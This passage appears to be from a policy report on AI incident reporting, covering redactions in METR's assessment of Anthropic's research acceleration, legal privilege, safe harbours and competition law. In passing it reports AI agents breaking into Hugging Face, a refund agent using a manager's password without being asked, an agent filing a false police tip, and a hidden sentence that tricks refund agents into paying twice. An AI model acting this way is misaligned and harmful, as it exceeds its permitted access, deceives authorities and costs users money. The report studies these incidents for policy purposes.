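Arnold and Llerena would go further and let companies anonymise and combine their reports, so that no company suffers for finding a problem. This would work for thousands of companies that use AI, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, so everyone would know which one was behind an anonymous report about agents that broke into a platform for sharing models.

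Secrecy also reduces the number of people who can help. Arnold and Llerena point out that academics, sceptics and employees of OpenAI and its competitors publicly raised many of the important questions about the Hugging Face breach within days. They could not have done so if the breach had only been reported confidentially to a state office.

### What redaction cost readers of METR's assessment

The clearest example of this drawback involves data about a company's research rather than an incident. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers from August 12 to October 29, 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between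 March 2024 and October 2025.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR was entitled to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

The evidence that remained public is much weaker than the conclusion. On a score that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's models improved at about 1.9 times their earlier rate. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. A reader with only this evidence can hardly tell a slight acceleration from a near tripling. METR had better evidence but could not show it, and admitted that readers had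 to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power or data, holding Anthropic back. However, Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Anyone forecasting whether progress will keep accelerating would want this analysis most.

METR could also compare two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in the public version that the effect of AI on its research was "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

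METR told readers that the public version of Anthropic's Risk Report understated the acceleration of AI development overall (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders who had only the public version could not have noticed that its wording differed from the confidential one. This is a strong argument for confidential access, even though METR's readers still can't check most of what it saw.

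Anthropic said it made the redactions because the details could help other developers accelerate. It explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors, so it gives evaluators deep access instead. Withholding details that could help others accelerate is reasonable for a company that wants the industry to slow down. But the same redactions protect its lead over competitors, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a given redaction serves.

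Anthropic also refused to show the evidence to the House of Commons business and trade committee. The committee's chair wrote to the company about the report on November 27, and White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that it could not provide the full report or the omitted information. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Commons committees can take evidence in private, so the danger of publication cannot be the only reason for the refusal. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena the company, which would give elected officials a way to insist on seeing the evidence.

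Redaction on this scale can be avoided. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered four companies early in 2026, the redacted information was not important to the conclusions except where METR noted it. The report assessed the risk from misaligned agents inside the companies, and evidence about misbehaviour probably reveals less about how to build a better model.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement. A financial auditor can publish a short opinion because accountants largely agree on how to check the books, but experts have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control, so a second expert might read the same evidence differently. Giving a second evaluator the same access would show whether they reach the same conclusion without publishing anything,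 although each additional reader increases the risk of a leak.

### Liability and legal privilege

The reviewer's note on the refund agent is useful to engineers, but it could also be used against the provider in court. If the retailer sues the provider for negligence, it generally has to show that the provider failed to take reasonable care. The note would help a great deal because it shows that the provider knew about the fault. A regulator could use the same note to argue that a violation was negligent or intentional, which is a condition for EU fines on providers of general-purpose models. In a more serious case, a prosecutor might use it as evidence of recklessness.

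Companies can therefore think it safer not to report problems. Arnold and Llerena warn that as long as reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. US federal courts offer a little protection, because a plaintiff generally can't use a later fix to an agent as proof of negligence. But many courts still admit the report that explains why the agent needed fixing.

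This is why companies often ask lawyers to lead an internal investigation. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and a related rule protects documents that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts. A court can order the provider to hand over the trace of the refund, but normally not its lawyer's memo about the trace.

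Courts also look at why a company commissioned a report. After a 2019 data breach at Capital One, customers sued the bank, and a court ordered it to give them a security company's report on the causes. The bank's lawyers had overseen the work, but the court found that the bank would have wanted a similar report for business reasons anyway.

To keep an incident report privileged, lawyers may restrict who reads it or ask investigators to put less in writing. The engineers who could prevent a similar incident may then never learn the cause. Giving the report to an authority can also end its privilege in later lawsuits. A company can run separate investigations for its lawyers and its engineers, but it would have to pay for both, and the engineers' findings would still not be privileged.

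### Safe harbours

A safe harbour limits the legal use of what a company or person reports in good faith. In US aviation, a pilot who breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it to NASA within ten days can normally avoid a penalty, even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. The FAA can still record the violation. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or pilots with another recent violation.

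Once companies have to file incident reports under CIRCIA, the US cyber incident law, it will bar plaintiffs from using those reports as evidence, along with any drafts written solely to prepare them. Courts will still be able to obtain a company's ordinary logs, even if they contain the same facts as the report.

GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours for AI incidents to encourage candid and early reports. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* had already proposed protecting developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting system. It also suggests that developers pay a deposit before joining and get it back gradually as long as they take part in good faith.

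A safe harbour could also protect negligent companies. Suppose the provider ignores the fault for a week, 300 customers at several retailers receive the wrong amount, and the provider then files a thorough report. If the report protected it from every lawsuit, the retailers would bear the cost of its delay. This kind of protection suits aviation better, because a pilot who makes a mistake is usually on board and so shares the risk, and radar and other crews may have recorded the mistake. AI agents' mistakes often harm strangers, and the company may hold the only evidence.

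The protection should therefore cover the report but not the underlying facts, and a company should lose it if it knew about a danger and waited. GovAI's proposed duty to preserve data matters here because protecting the report does little harm to victims if the logs still exist. But narrower protection gives cautious lawyers less reason to approve a candid report. A pilot could start with near misses, where there is usually no victim whose claim the protection would weaken. It would also show whether companies report more when their reports are protected, which nobody yet knows for AI.

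### Competition law

In the United States and the EU, competition law prohibits agreements between companies that unduly restrict competition. Exchanging information can also be illegal if it helps rivals predict one another's prices, output or plans. The retailer's session count of 41,000 and the price per session are this kind of information. A hidden sentence that tricks refund agents does not help rivals make such predictions, and developers can normally exchange it lawfully if they use it for security and each decides independently how to respond.

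It is harder to tell whether sharing is lawful when a developer warns its rivals about a dangerous ability in an unreleased model, because the warning may reveal what the developer plans to sell next. Agreeing on a response is even riskier legally. If six developers agree to delay new models until they have all fixed a flaw, they are jointly restricting supply, and a good motive does not automatically make that lawful.

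The Frontier Model Forum built its legal arrangements for sharing information partly to comply with competition law. Companies could also send sensitive figures to a neutral third party, which would return only totals. Both arrangements need lawyers and preparation, so companies are unlikely to set them up during an incident.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes much of this difficulty for cyberattacks. It protects companies from lawsuits and antitrust claims over sharing signs of a cyber threat with one another or the federal government. Before sharing, companies must remove personal information that they know is not directly related to the threat. Information they give the federal government is exempt from public records laws and keeps its legal privilege, and authorities generally can't use it to regulate lawful activities. The act protects only the sharing, so a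 customer could still sue a company over poor security that led to an incident.

As of December 5, 2026, the act is in force until December 11. It expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it through short-term funding laws, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to use the annual defence bill to extend the act to 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has refused to allow a long-term renewal unless Congress adds a provision against government pressure on social media companies.

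Its coverage of AI incidents is uncertain because it defines a cyber threat as an action that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security of a system or its information. The definition does not require a human attacker.

| Information a company might share | Does the act protect the sharing? |
|---|---|
| A hidden sentence that makes agents pay twice | Probably |
| The addresses from which agents broke into Hugging Face | Probably |
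| A refund agent's unprompted use of a manager's password | Arguably, because the agent got around a security control |
| Signs that a rival is copying a model through its answers | Uncertain |
| An agent's false tip to the police | Probably not, because the form worked as intended |
| An agent's habit of misreading prices | No |

Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that the existing definitions could arguably cover much of what is needed for AI. He still wants Congress to add terms for things like distillation attacks, and he favours a medium-term renewal of the current text to give lawmakers time to add them. But an update limited to attacks would leave out ordinary malfunctions and much of the misbehaviour that companies disclosed in 2026.

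Daniel has seen little change in information sharing since the original act expired, although he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting to share. Established security companies already have contracts, contacts and lawyers who know the rules. AI developers and the businesses that use their agents are mostly new to sharing, so another lapse would probably affect them more.
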